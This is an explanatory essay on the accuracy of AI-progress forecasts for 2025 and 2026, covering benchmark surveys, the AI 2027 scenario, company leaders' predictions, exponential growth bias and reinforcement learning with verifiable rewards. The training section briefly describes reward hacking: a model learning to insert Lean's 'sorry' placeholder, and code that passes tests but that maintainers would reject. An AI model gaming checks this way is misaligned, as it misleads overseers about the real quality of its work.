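Among the benchmarks, forecasts were least accurate for Cybench. Epoch AI read the respondents' few dozen written explanations and found two likely mistakes. Respondents stressed how hard the tasks were but didn't extrapolate the existing trend. They also expected companies to keep quiet about high scores, because a model that is good at hacking would attract scrutiny.

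Part of the error came from the survey. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) explain in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that they told respondents the best score so far was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45% for an OpenAI model. If respondents had added the same 27 points to the correct starting figure, the median forecast would have been 72%, and the error would have been half as large.

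On SWE-bench Verified, respondents who expected a high score argued that the tasks suited reasoning models, that companies trained specifically for them, and that scores usually rise quickly once they pass the middle of the scale. Epoch AI finds these arguments sensible and is slightly puzzled that scores stopped at 81%. Faulty questions probably make up only 5% to 10% of the test, and at least one model had solved 87% of the problems. The starting figure may have misled people here too. Several had in mind the 71.7% that OpenAI reported for o3, but Binksmith and colleagues rejected that score because o3 had five attempts at each problem. The best score that counted in December 2024 was 62%.

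### Revenue, risk levels and public concern

The survey's largest error was in forecasting the combined annualized revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of respondents' 80% ranges included it.

The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct base. The outdated starting figure therefore accounts for about 40% of the shortfall. The rest arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year, which hardly anyone had foreseen.

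The median forecast in the survey was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The actual share rose from about 0.4% to 0.6%. Epoch AI suspects that many respondents picked a small round number, but a few expected more than 5% because they thought job losses and safety fears would alarm the public.

Respondents also forecast how OpenAI would rate the dangers of its models. They gave a 60% chance that its rating for cybersecurity would rise and 65% for autonomy, and both rose. They gave 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counts that rating as having risen too, although Binksmith and colleagues had expected to leave the question unresolved because OpenAI had replaced its rating system. The average Brier penalty is 0.14 without the weapons forecast and 0.26 with it, which is no better than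 answering 50% every time.

These results are nearly the reverse of what Prieto found for the Metaculus tournament, where forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated it on most other things. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, showed an extreme version of this reversed pattern. In a retrospective on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reported overestimating nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath but underestimating revenue, with a forecast of about $17 billion. For an older set of Metaculus questions, from 2019 and 2020, Prieto's analysis, published by Open Philanthropy (2023), found no sign of bias in the 34 that had resolved.

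### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest ran the survey again for 2026 and closed it on January 25. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, it still covers benchmarks, revenue and public opinion, and adds the speed-up people get from using AI. One question is how fast METR's time horizon will double. Traders in Manifold's play-money market on the same question, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, give a median of just under four months. METR's November update implies 3.6 months, though the traders may already have known this figure when they bet.

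Cotra's January forecast of METR's time horizon belonged to a wider set, which covers much the same quantities as the survey:

| Measure | At the start of 2026 | Cotra's median for the end of 2026 | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR 50% time horizon | 4 h 49 min | 24 hours | About 40 hours in November |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 154 | 169 | 161 in August |
| FrontierMath, original problems | 41% | About 80% | Traders 99% sure of at least 80% |

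The figure of 161 comes from AI Futures Project (2026), which puts the index's growth at 15 points a year. At that rate, the index would reach about 167 by the end of December, just short of Cotra's forecast, though newer models may have pushed it higher. The FrontierMath odds come from Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* and are not a score. On this evidence, Cotra's forecast was too low for the time horizon and about right for the broad index.

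Cotra's correction may have gone too far. Weeks after the first forecast, Planned Obsolescence (2026) gave a new guess of more than 100 hours by the end of the year. The November figure is closer to the January median than to the new guess, although it does not cover the newest models.

The January post also listed ten tasks. Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each of the five easier ones by the end of the year and about a 20% chance for each of the five harder ones, which adds up to five expected successes. By mid-August, a generous count was four. AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved every problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. It could probably make a passable visual novel from a one-paragraph request, and it had produced publishable mathematics, though not yet a well-written paper.

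On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra estimated that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than forecast, with mathematics well ahead but logistics and video roughly on schedule. Nobody had seen an AI organise a 100-guest wedding, which Cotra considers far off, and it was doubtful that one could organise even a child's birthday party. Cotra's list of milestones is somewhat biased in AI's favour because Cotra chose tasks that are easy to specify.

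### How the authors of AI 2027 graded it

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published a detailed scenario called AI 2027, in which AI becomes better than the best human coders in March 2027 and reaches superintelligence within the year. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the first months of the scenario with what actually happened. On the quantitative predictions, progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, a year of the scenario would take about 18 months.

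The coding forecast was one of the clearest errors. In the scenario, the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI was forecast to reach a $500 billion valuation in June but did so in October. Its annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario.

The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. When each of the 15 numerical predictions counts equally, the mean pace is 75% and the median is 84%. But seven of them are about computing power, so the project averaged within each category first to keep these from dominating. That seems right, for the same reason that related forecasting questions should not each count in full.

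The result for time horizons depends on whether an error in the project's graph is corrected. The group had published a curve showing how the horizon would grow if the scenario came true. The blogger titotal criticized the model behind the scenario's dates in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, and the group accepted that its curve did not match what the model typically produced. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve but 1.04 times the pace of the corrected one, so the corrected forecast was on target for 2025.

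AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports that fixing problems found by titotal and another critic moved the median date for a superhuman coder in one version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029. That version used the estimates of Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, whose personal median was already 2030. The scenario was therefore faster than he, at least, expected, so progress at 65% of its pace is a smaller miss than it would be for a median forecast.

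In August 2026 the group raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. Some of that increase reflects actual progress. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already noted that coding agents were improving faster than its authors expected. But the estimate also rose because the new calculation leaves out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the inaccurate one for SWE-bench.

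In the central path of AI 2027's corrected model, the 80% time horizon is about 120 hours, or three working weeks, at the end of 2026. GPT-6 Astra's is probably about 7 to 10 hours, which makes the scenario's forecast too high by a factor of at least twelve. LEAP's experts were too low by a factor of two or three, but they were forecasting only eight months ahead, compared with 20 months for AI 2027.

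### Confident forecasts by company leaders

At the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, on March 10, 2025, Dario Amodei described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months" (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. Fortune (2025) included the "may" in its article but not in the caption under his photograph.

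The first deadline therefore fell between June and September 2025. Amodei did not say whose code he meant. After six months, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot to grade the forecast. It gave an F and estimated that AI wrote 20% to 25% of code in production across the industry. A chatbot's reading of industry surveys is weak evidence, but the forecast looks less accurate for the whole industry than for Anthropic.

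The forecast seems to have failed even at Anthropic. Amodei said in October that it was "absolutely true" within the company, then qualified this to "many teams". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) drew on public remarks and private conversations with staff, and estimated that AI wrote roughly half of the code merged into the company's shared codebase. A minority of teams had reached 90%. Counting every throwaway script could bring the company-wide figure close to 90%, but few people would understand the forecast that way.

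Redwood Research guessed that Amodei's forecast would come true at Anthropic 9 to 15 months after he made it, and Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* later reported that it had. Amodei was right about the direction but expected the change too soon. Redwood Research also thought that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would probably become less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of little value.

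In the same talk, Amodei said he was 70% to 80% confident that within two to four years AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do any job that a person can do on a computer. The mathematical proofs of 2026 make the claim about Nobel winners look much better, while the claim about computer work remains open. He later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that progress had gone about as he expected, give or take "a year or two". That margin is reasonable for a forecast of several years but too wide for one of three to six months.

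Other leaders have missed too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 as failed, along with Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The second verdict is debatable, because by September 2025 Anthropic's coding agent was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year. The site has settled five forecasts and counts one as correct, the Olympiad gold medal. This is a poor guide to how often company leaders are right, because the site collects what it calls the loudest predictions and uses AI models to check its verdicts.

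Anthropic's boldest forecast is that extremely capable AI will arrive by early 2027, which is now close. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicts that this forecast will have been clearly refuted by mid-2027.

### METR's experiment with experienced developers

In early 2025 METR tested whether AI tools made experienced programmers faster. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks, such as fixing bugs, on large open-source projects they had contributed to for years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers expected AI to cut their completion time by 24%. Economists METR consulted predicted a cut of 39%, and machine-learning researchers 38%.

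The work took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. Afterwards they still believed that it had saved them 20% of their time.

All of these forecasts were about usefulness, and a perfect forecast of benchmark scores would not have corrected them. Like METR's experiment, SWE-bench Verified uses issues from open-source projects, and AI's scores on it rose during the same months. But the benchmark counts how many of an AI's fixes pass the tests, while METR's experiment timed people who already knew the code and had to explain the problem to the AI, wait, check the answer and bring it up to the project's standards. A maintainer who can fix a bug alone in 30 minutes saves no time by spending five minutes instructing an AI, ten waiting for a working fix, and 15 checking and tidying it.

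The experiment had only sixteen participants and, as AI Futures Project points out, covered only the tools of early 2025. AI Futures Project reports that METR later found AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thinks these figures are too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The developers' original forecast amounted to 1.3 times as fast, so it may have been wrong only about the timing.

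People's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work are still much higher than anything METR has measured. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated their coding speed-up at about four times. They had better tools than METR's first participants and do different work. However, the developers in METR's first experiment could not tell that AI had slowed them down, which is good reason to be wary of the staff's figure.

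### What separates the accurate forecasts from the slow ones

The accurate forecasts mostly looked about a year ahead, while some of those that expected the slowest progress predicted that a result achieved in 2026 would arrive in the mid-2030s. Errors in a growth rate compound over time. If a quantity doubles every four months and a forecaster assumes it doubles every seven, the forecast is too low by a factor of 2.4 after one year and about 14 after three.

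Short-range forecasts can also be inaccurate, though. Hypermind's forecasters badly missed the MATH score less than a year ahead, and a model passed LEAP's 2026 forecast for hard programming problems within weeks. Prieto found no clear difference in accuracy between Metaculus questions that ran for less than a year and those that ran for about two years.

Accuracy also depends on who is forecasting, but optimism about AI doesn't seem to help. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast benchmark results slightly less accurately than people who expected them later, though chance could easily explain the difference. Three members of the AI Futures Project, whose scenario predicted faster progress than occurred, did well on the survey's one-year questions, placing 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. The survey's respondents may have done well because they followed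 AI news closely. Many of the XPT's participants in 2022 did not, and the group underestimated the pace of progress.

Whether forecasts turn out too high or too low also depends on the year. Cotra's forecasts were somewhat too high on benchmarks for 2025 and too low on most capabilities for 2026. Cotra made the two sets about a year apart, so a fixed habit of underestimation can't explain both. AI improved faster in the second year than in the first, especially at mathematics. If AI Digest had first run its survey a year later, its medians might well have been too low.

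Accuracy varied most clearly with the type of quantity being forecast. Forecasters did best on scores for existing benchmarks, where they had a recent figure and a trend to extend. They underestimated progress most on mathematical firsts, such as a proof of a famous conjecture, which have no score that rises gradually beforehand. They overestimated how much or how soon AI would change people's work and opinions. Revenue was an exception. It also depends on how much people use AI, but the AI Digest respondents forecast only about half of the actual figure, even though they were more optimistic about AI than almost anyone.

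## How people misjudge accelerating and S-shaped growth

People may underestimate the pace of AI progress because they extend trends in a straight line. If a quantity grows by a constant percentage, a straight line falls further and further behind it. Test scores have a ceiling and tend to follow an S-shaped curve, so a straight line can be too low at first and too high later. Psychologists have plenty of evidence that people misjudge such curves when thinking about abstract numbers, savings or epidemics, but there is much less evidence that this explains errors in AI forecasts.

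### Exponential growth bias

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same factor in every period. People tend to underestimate how large such a quantity will become, which researchers call exponential growth bias. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) probably published the first experiment on it. They showed people series such as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, with one number per year, and asked them to predict a later value. In this series, the correct value five years after the last number is about 22,000.

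People's answers followed a simple rule, which Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, summarise:

correct yearly factor = e^b

factor people used = α · e^(βb)

Here b is the growth rate, which is 1 in this series. α is a person's general willingness to give large numbers and was usually close to 1. β is the share of the growth rate the person takes into account, which for most people was about 0.20 with numbers and 0.04 with graphs. Someone with an α of 1 and a β of 0.20 starts at 148, multiplies by only 1.22 each year, and predicts about 400 instead of 22,000. When people had to fill in each year separately, they used the same factor at every step, so they seem to have understood that growth compounds but badly underestimated its rate.

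*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* reports an experiment in which more data made predictions worse. Wagenaar and Timmers gave 128 psychology students three, five or seven numbers covering the same rise. Predictions from three numbers were about three times as high as predictions from seven, possibly because the steps between neighbouring numbers look smaller when there are more of them. If this carries over to AI, progress may look less dramatic on a chart that includes every new model than on one with a single model per year.

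*Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) defines the bias as a tendency to treat exponential functions as straight lines. It uses American surveys from 1977 and 1983 that asked people how much they would repay in total on a $1,000 purchase over 12 monthly instalments, and what interest rate that implied. Someone who answers $1,200 might say the rate is 20%, but it is about 35% a year, because the borrower owes the full $1,000 only for the first month. Households that made larger errors borrowed more and saved less.

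This is a rough measure of the bias, since it depends on a single question that requires several calculations. Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, asked a representative sample of Americans ten questions about investments and paid them for accuracy. Participants were free to use calculators or ask friends. Levy and Tasoff assumed that each person compounds only a share, a, of the growth and adds the rest in a straight line:

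perceived multiple after T periods = (1 + a·i)^T + (1 − a)·i·T

The parameter a measures how fully a person accounts for compounding. A person with a = 1 gets the right answer, and one with a = 0 ignores compounding completely. About a third of the sample had a = 0, the median was 0.6, and 96% were below 1. Age and education made no clear difference.

The formula gives a rough idea of how people might misjudge AI trends. METR first estimated that time horizons double every seven months, and recent estimates are close to four. The table assumes that people know the correct growth for one year, which is 3.3-fold with a seven-month doubling time or eightfold with a four-month one, and then forecast three years ahead.

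| Doubling time | Correct multiple after three years | Median person (a = 0.6) | No compounding (a = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 35 | 16 | 8 |
| 4 months | 512 | 149 | 22 |

The median person's answer is too low by a factor of 2.2 in the first case and 3.4 in the second. These figures are only illustrations, because Levy and Tasoff fitted the formula to questions about savings, which grow far more slowly.

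Some people underestimate growth by even more than a straight-line projection would. Christandl and Fetchenhauer, quoted by Econlib (2009), asked people to estimate the effect of economic growth. The correct answer was 238.64%, which matches growth of 5% a year compounded over 25 years. About 90% of participants guessed too low, and only 10–15% gave a figure between half and double the correct answer. If the question was about 5% a year for 25 years, ignoring compounding would give 125%, which is still within that range. Experts underestimated less than others.

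People can extrapolate some trends well. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to continue trends in scatterplots. The participants continued straight trends precisely and with little bias.

### Epidemic curves and better displays

Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, studied the bias in late March 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic kept exponential growth in the news every day. They asked 227 students at Swiss universities, none of whom studied science or mathematics, about an epidemic that starts with 974 cases. They told half the students that cases grow by 26% a day and the other half that cases double every three days, which is the same rate. After 30 days there would be about a million cases.

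The median answer was 15,000 in the first group and 256,000 in the second. The answers were too low for 90% of the students in the first group and 67% in the second. When the epidemic grew more slowly and the correct answer was about 13,000, the medians were 5,000 and 15,000, so the group with doubling times was slightly too high. Between 83% and 91% of the students thought that most of the others had underestimated the growth, but knowing about the bias did not protect them from it.

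This seems to favour reporting AI progress in doubling times, as METR does, but doubling times don't always reduce the number of steps. A doubling every three days means ten steps in a month instead of the 30 in a daily rate. With AI, a four-month doubling time usually replaces a yearly figure, which triples the number of steps. In Levy and Tasoff's model, people make larger errors when there are more steps. The median person in that model would expect about 72-fold growth from nine doublings, which is even further below the correct 512-fold than their estimate for three eightfold increases. Nobody seems to have tested which form works better for AI.

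Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked Americans to estimate the number of US cases on each of the previous five days. Participants underestimated the growth by 45.7% on average. Their estimates were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, as happens when someone draws a straight line through a curve. A three-sentence warning reduced the bias but didn't remove it. In another experiment, participants learned that cases were doubling every three days and predicted the number 15 days later. Those who made predictions in three-day steps gave final figures 2.7 times as high as those who predicted only the final number.

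Logarithmic scales help people predict some curves. On such a scale, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of several epidemics and asked them to predict the number of cases on day 30. When cases grew by an average of 31% a day, predictions from logarithmic charts were close to the correct figure, and predictions from ordinary charts were clearly lower. At 36% or more, logarithmic charts mostly helped only when compared with ordinary charts whose axis extended far above the data, which made the early growth look flat.

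According to *Highlights in psychology*, Melnik-Leroy and colleagues found that people make more mistakes when describing logarithmic charts, while ordinary charts mislead them about the future. A short mathematics lesson reduced both problems, but a graph that Levy and Tasoff gave their participants had no effect. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* notes that a calculator can fix errors of arithmetic but not misunderstandings of how growth works. Participants in that study also strongly overestimated their own accuracy.

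One remedy is to show the trend as a decline. Timmers and Wagenaar showed 35 students falling series, such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097, 403, whose value five years later is 3. The best quarter of the students predicted correctly, and the median β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65. At those values, a typical student would predict about 10 instead of 3, a much smaller error than predicting 400 instead of 22,000 for a rising series. Most of the drop in a falling series happens before the prediction starts, and the series can't go below zero. Falling prices or error rates might therefore give people a better sense of AI progress than rising scores, though this too is a guess.

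### Tests on AI itself

Some research addresses AI directly, but it doesn't settle the question. The University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds* describes two experiments by Nathan Meikle and Bryan Bonner with several hundred Americans. Meikle and Bonner concluded that people underestimate AI because of exponential growth bias. They also found that people reject unwelcome consequences of fast progress, even when they predicted the growth rate themselves. The work goes back to Meikle's doctoral research, *Unaware or Unaccepting* (2018). In two of its six studies, Meikle tested whether people underestimate how quickly AI will progress and whether the bias increases with faster growth and longer horizons.

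Meikle illustrates the bias with a choice between a billion dollars and a penny that doubles 64 times, and says the penny grows to more than $184 billion. The correct figure is about $184 quadrillion, a million times as much.

Experiments like these are hard to interpret because there is no agreed correct answer for what AI will do decades from now. A low forecast might come from misjudging a curve or from doubting that the curve will continue. Meikle's other explanation, that people don't want machines to surpass them, also fits some forecasters poorly. Most people in AI Digest's 2025 survey saw a real risk of catastrophe from AI but still expected rapid progress.

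A better test would show people real data up to 2024, such as METR's time horizons, and compare their predictions with what happened next. Different groups could see the data on different scales. No such study seems to exist, so applying the bias to AI is still mostly an argument by analogy. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) makes the analogy explicitly. It also extends a seven-month doubling time to 2030 to predict AI 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 and 200 times as capable as GPT-5. But the doubling time describes task length, and an AI that can do tasks 200 times as long isn't 200 times as capable in any obvious sense.

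### Scores with a ceiling

Exponential growth bias makes forecasts too low, but many AI forecasts are about percentages, which cannot grow exponentially for long. If the log-odds of a benchmark score p, log(p/(1−p)), rise by one every six months, the score follows an S-shaped curve. The table compares this curve with two straight lines, one through the first two scores and one through the third and fourth.

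| Months | Log-odds | Actual score | Line through 12% and 27% | Line through 50% and 73% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 12% | – | – |
| 6 | −1 | 27% | – | – |
| 12 | 0 | 50% | 42% | – |
| 18 | 1 | 73% | 57% | – |
| 24 | 2 | 88% | 72% | 96% |
| 30 | 3 | 95% | 87% | 119% |

The early straight line is 8 points too low after one step and 16 after two. The later one is 8 points too high after one step, and after two it predicts an impossible score above 100%. Extending a straight line therefore underestimates scores early on and overestimates them later, even though the AI improves at a constant rate throughout. This happens because the score, p, rises at a speed proportional to p(1−p), which is greatest at 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%.

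Someone who has learned to expect exponential growth does no better here. The first two scores differ by a factor of 2.25, and multiplying by 2.25 twice more gives 61% and then an impossible 137%. In this example the odds, p/(1−p), grow exponentially instead, by a factor of 2.7 every six months.

The results in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* loosely fit this pattern. Forecasts were too low for OSWorld and Cybench, which started at 24.5% and 35%, and too high for SWE-bench Verified, which started at 55%. But the median forecast for FrontierMath, which started at only 2%, was almost exactly right. The respondents who expected SWE-bench scores to rise faster in the middle of the scale also weren't extrapolating in a straight line.

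S-shaped curves are also hard to recognise early. At log-odds of −3 the score is 4.7%, while an exponential that starts out on the same curve would be at 5.0%. The two only separate clearly later, so early data can't be used to find the ceiling. This matters in disputes over whether a trend will continue. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* accuses doubters of "exponential blindness" and gives the example of University of Pennsylvania researchers who argued that METR's apparent exponential was an S-curve about to flatten, on the same day that OpenAI and Anthropic released new models.

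The time horizon has kept growing, so the prediction of a plateau looks wrong so far. But the researchers had seen the exponential trend and fitted a different curve to the data, partly to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, so it is unfair to call their mistake "blindness". No one could have told which curve was right from new models released on a single day.

### Stale baselines

Forecasters usually start from the latest figure they know and tend to adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. In AI the starting figure is often out of date, and an old figure is normally too low because the best score so far can only rise. If a quantity doubles every four months, a figure from six months ago is too low by a factor of 2.8. In the log-odds example, someone who starts from a six-month-old score of 27% and correctly adds a year of progress predicts 73%, but the actual score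 will be 88%.

LEAP's eighth survey shows how much the starting figure can matter. The longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the Forecasting Research Institute opened the survey and 3.1 hours by the time it closed. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, about 2.3 times the starting figure. The same multiple of 3.1 hours would have been about 7 hours, at the low end of what GPT-6 Astra has probably reached. The starting figure may therefore explain most of the miss. But it may explain less, because people who knew about the jump to 3.1 hours might have expected slower growth over the rest of the year.

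AI Digest's survey also gave respondents starting figures for Cybench and company revenue that were already too low. Starting figures can be too high, as with the FrontierMath score OpenAI reported for o3.

A forecaster who starts from an outdated figure but gets everything else right will predict events too late by roughly the figure's age. An error of six months is serious in a forecast for the end of the year, but it can't explain a nine-year miss like the Metaculus forecast of about 2035 for the Riemann proof, which came in November 2026.

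### Right curve, wrong rate

Many of the people who underestimated AI progress did not assume it would be linear. LEAP's experts and superforecasters expected time horizons to double at about METR's original rate, so they may have understood exponential growth well.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* also extrapolated from an old rate, a doubling every seven months. Starting from GPT-5's 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, that rate gives about 10 hours for the leading model by November 2026. METR's figure for GPT-6 Astra is about 40 hours, so a forecast that many readers would have found extreme was too low by a factor of about four.

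People may be particularly bad at judging the effect of a change in growth rate. Schonger and Sele also asked how many cases a country would avoid if it slowed its epidemic's growth from 26% to 9% a day. The answer is about 985,000, and most students' estimates were far too low. Their errors were larger than their answers about each rate separately would suggest. If people make the same mistake when growth speeds up, someone who hears that a doubling time has fallen from seven months to four may know that progress is faster but greatly underestimate the difference.

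Hypermind's 2021 forecasts for MATH also had a reasonable shape. The median forecasts rose from the starting score of 6.9% to 52% in 2025, with a larger gain each year, as expected on the lower half of an S-shaped curve. But the forecasters expected less than half the actual speed. In log-odds, their forecasts rose by about 0.7 a year, while actual scores rose by an average of about 1.5 a year to reach the 97% that leading models achieved by 2025.

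Exponential growth bias can't fully explain the public's long-range forecasts, which are slower than even linear growth would imply. In LEAP's eighth survey, the public expected the 80% time horizon to grow by 1.5 hours in about eight months, reaching 3 hours by the end of 2026. If it kept growing by the same amount every eight months, it would reach eight hours in early 2029, but the public's median forecast for tasks of that length was 2037, eight years later.

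Even people who study these trends for a living can underestimate them. Ajeya Cotra's January forecast of a 24-hour time horizon implied a doubling about every five months. That was already faster than METR's original trend, but Cotra soon thought the forecast was much too conservative.

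## Why code and mathematics improved faster than past trends implied

Extending a trend works only while its causes stay the same, and in code and mathematics they changed. From late 2024, AI companies trained models heavily on problems whose answers a program can check, and let the models use far more computation on each problem. Progress in pretraining, the first stage of a model's training, also sped up at OpenAI in 2026 after about three slow years. The evidence for each change is fairly good, but the changes overlap in time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

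### Rewards a program can check

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training makes the outputs that earned high rewards more likely. Human judges are a slow and expensive way to assign those rewards. In code and mathematics, a program can often assign them instead, by running tests or comparing an answer with the known one. Researchers call this a verifiable reward.

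One training step on a coding task might go like this, with made-up numbers:

1. The model reads a bug report and the project's code, then writes eight separate fixes, with its reasoning before each.
2. A program runs each fix against tests that the model has not seen. Two pass and get a reward of 1, and the other six get 0, so the average is 0.25.
3. The software subtracts the average from each reward. That leaves +0.75 for the fixes that passed and −0.25 for those that failed.
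4. It adjusts the model so that the text of the two successful attempts, including the reasoning, becomes slightly more likely in that situation, and the text of the failed ones slightly less likely.

The model reads a theorem stated in Lean and writes eight proofs of it in Lean. If Lean accepts only one, that proof gets +0.875 and the others get −0.125, so a rare success has a larger effect than a common one. The grading program must also reject any proof that contains "sorry", Lean's word for a gap to fill in later, because otherwise the model would soon learn to use it.

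If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need many problems that the model solves some of the time, and harder ones as it improves. Automatic marking makes this practical. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning recipe with sustained log-linear gains, meaning that each doubling of training adds roughly the same improvement.

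Some programs check work more reliably than others. Lean accepts a wrong proof only if Lean itself has a fault, though someone may have stated the wrong theorem. Tests cover only the cases their writers thought of. According to METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. A model trained on tests like these gets full reward for code that passes, even if its users would reject it.

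### The change of pace in late 2024

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Epoch AI calculates that the top score on its Capabilities Index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Extending the old trend from the best conventional model of September 2024, which scored 133, would have given a forecast of about 143 for June 2026, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162.

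In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether the change was real. It fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier data and checked how well each predicted the following six months. For the index, METR's time horizons and a group of mathematics benchmarks, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models jumped ahead once and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several curves that keep bending upwards also predicted well, so the test can't distinguish a single change of pace from a continuing acceleration.

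Epoch AI found no acceleration on a fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies have not focused their training on such restricted conditions, which may be why progress stayed steady. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

Pairs of related models give a cleaner comparison. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on V3, a conventional model it had released 25 days earlier. Epoch AI scores V3 at 133 and R1 at 140, a gain that would have taken about a year at the old rate. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) similarly compares GPT-4o with o3. The two models were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. Much of that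 gain came from reinforcement learning.

Progress sped up at different times at different companies. In a recent comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist points out that the faster trend of 2024 was OpenAI's. Anthropic's progress sped up only in late 2025, also by a factor of about two. Some people attribute its acceleration to AI helping with the research, but nostalgebraist asks whether reasoning training just arrived later at Anthropic. If so, each company has sped up once, and forecasters should expect progress to continue at the new rate rather than keep accelerating.

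### More computation on each problem

Reasoning models write out long chains of working before they answer, and a company can also run the same model many times on the same problem. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
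|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Repeated attempts may be one reason the great mathematical results of 2026 looked so sudden. Suppose a new model raises the chance of solving a certain kind of problem from 0.1% to 1%. Scores on a benchmark that allows one attempt per problem would barely change, but a company that can afford 100 attempts would go from about a 10% chance of a famous result to about 63%.

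The formula applies only if there is a way to pick out the successful attempt. Lean does this for proofs with little computation. But if the checker is a set of tests that wrongly accepts 1% of bad programs, and only 1% of the model's programs are good, then about half of the programs that pass will be bad, however many attempts the model makes.

Attempts by the same model are also far from independent, because they share the same gaps in knowledge. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of half the tasks in a benchmark and no chance of solving the rest. Its average is 5%, so the table would give 40% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The true figures are 33% and 50%, and further attempts cannot raise the score above 50%. Real results look somewhat like this. GPT-5 failed every attempt at around a third of METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, so repetition would probably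 have helped little with those.

Forecasters can greatly overestimate a model if they mistake its score over several attempts for its success rate on a single attempt. Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks in a reverse-engineering benchmark within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, single-attempt success rates of about 70% for Astra and 25% for Sol would produce those scores.

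Teams of agents can do better than independent attempts, because they can divide up the approaches and build on each other's partial results. OpenAI used 10,000 of them on Navier–Stokes. The software that organises a model's work can also greatly affect its results. Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, for $19,000 with OpenAI's own software, which keeps the model's reasoning from one request to the next. With the benchmark's standard software, it scored 62.7% for $26,000. Forecasters would have had to predict the software as well as the model to anticipate that result.

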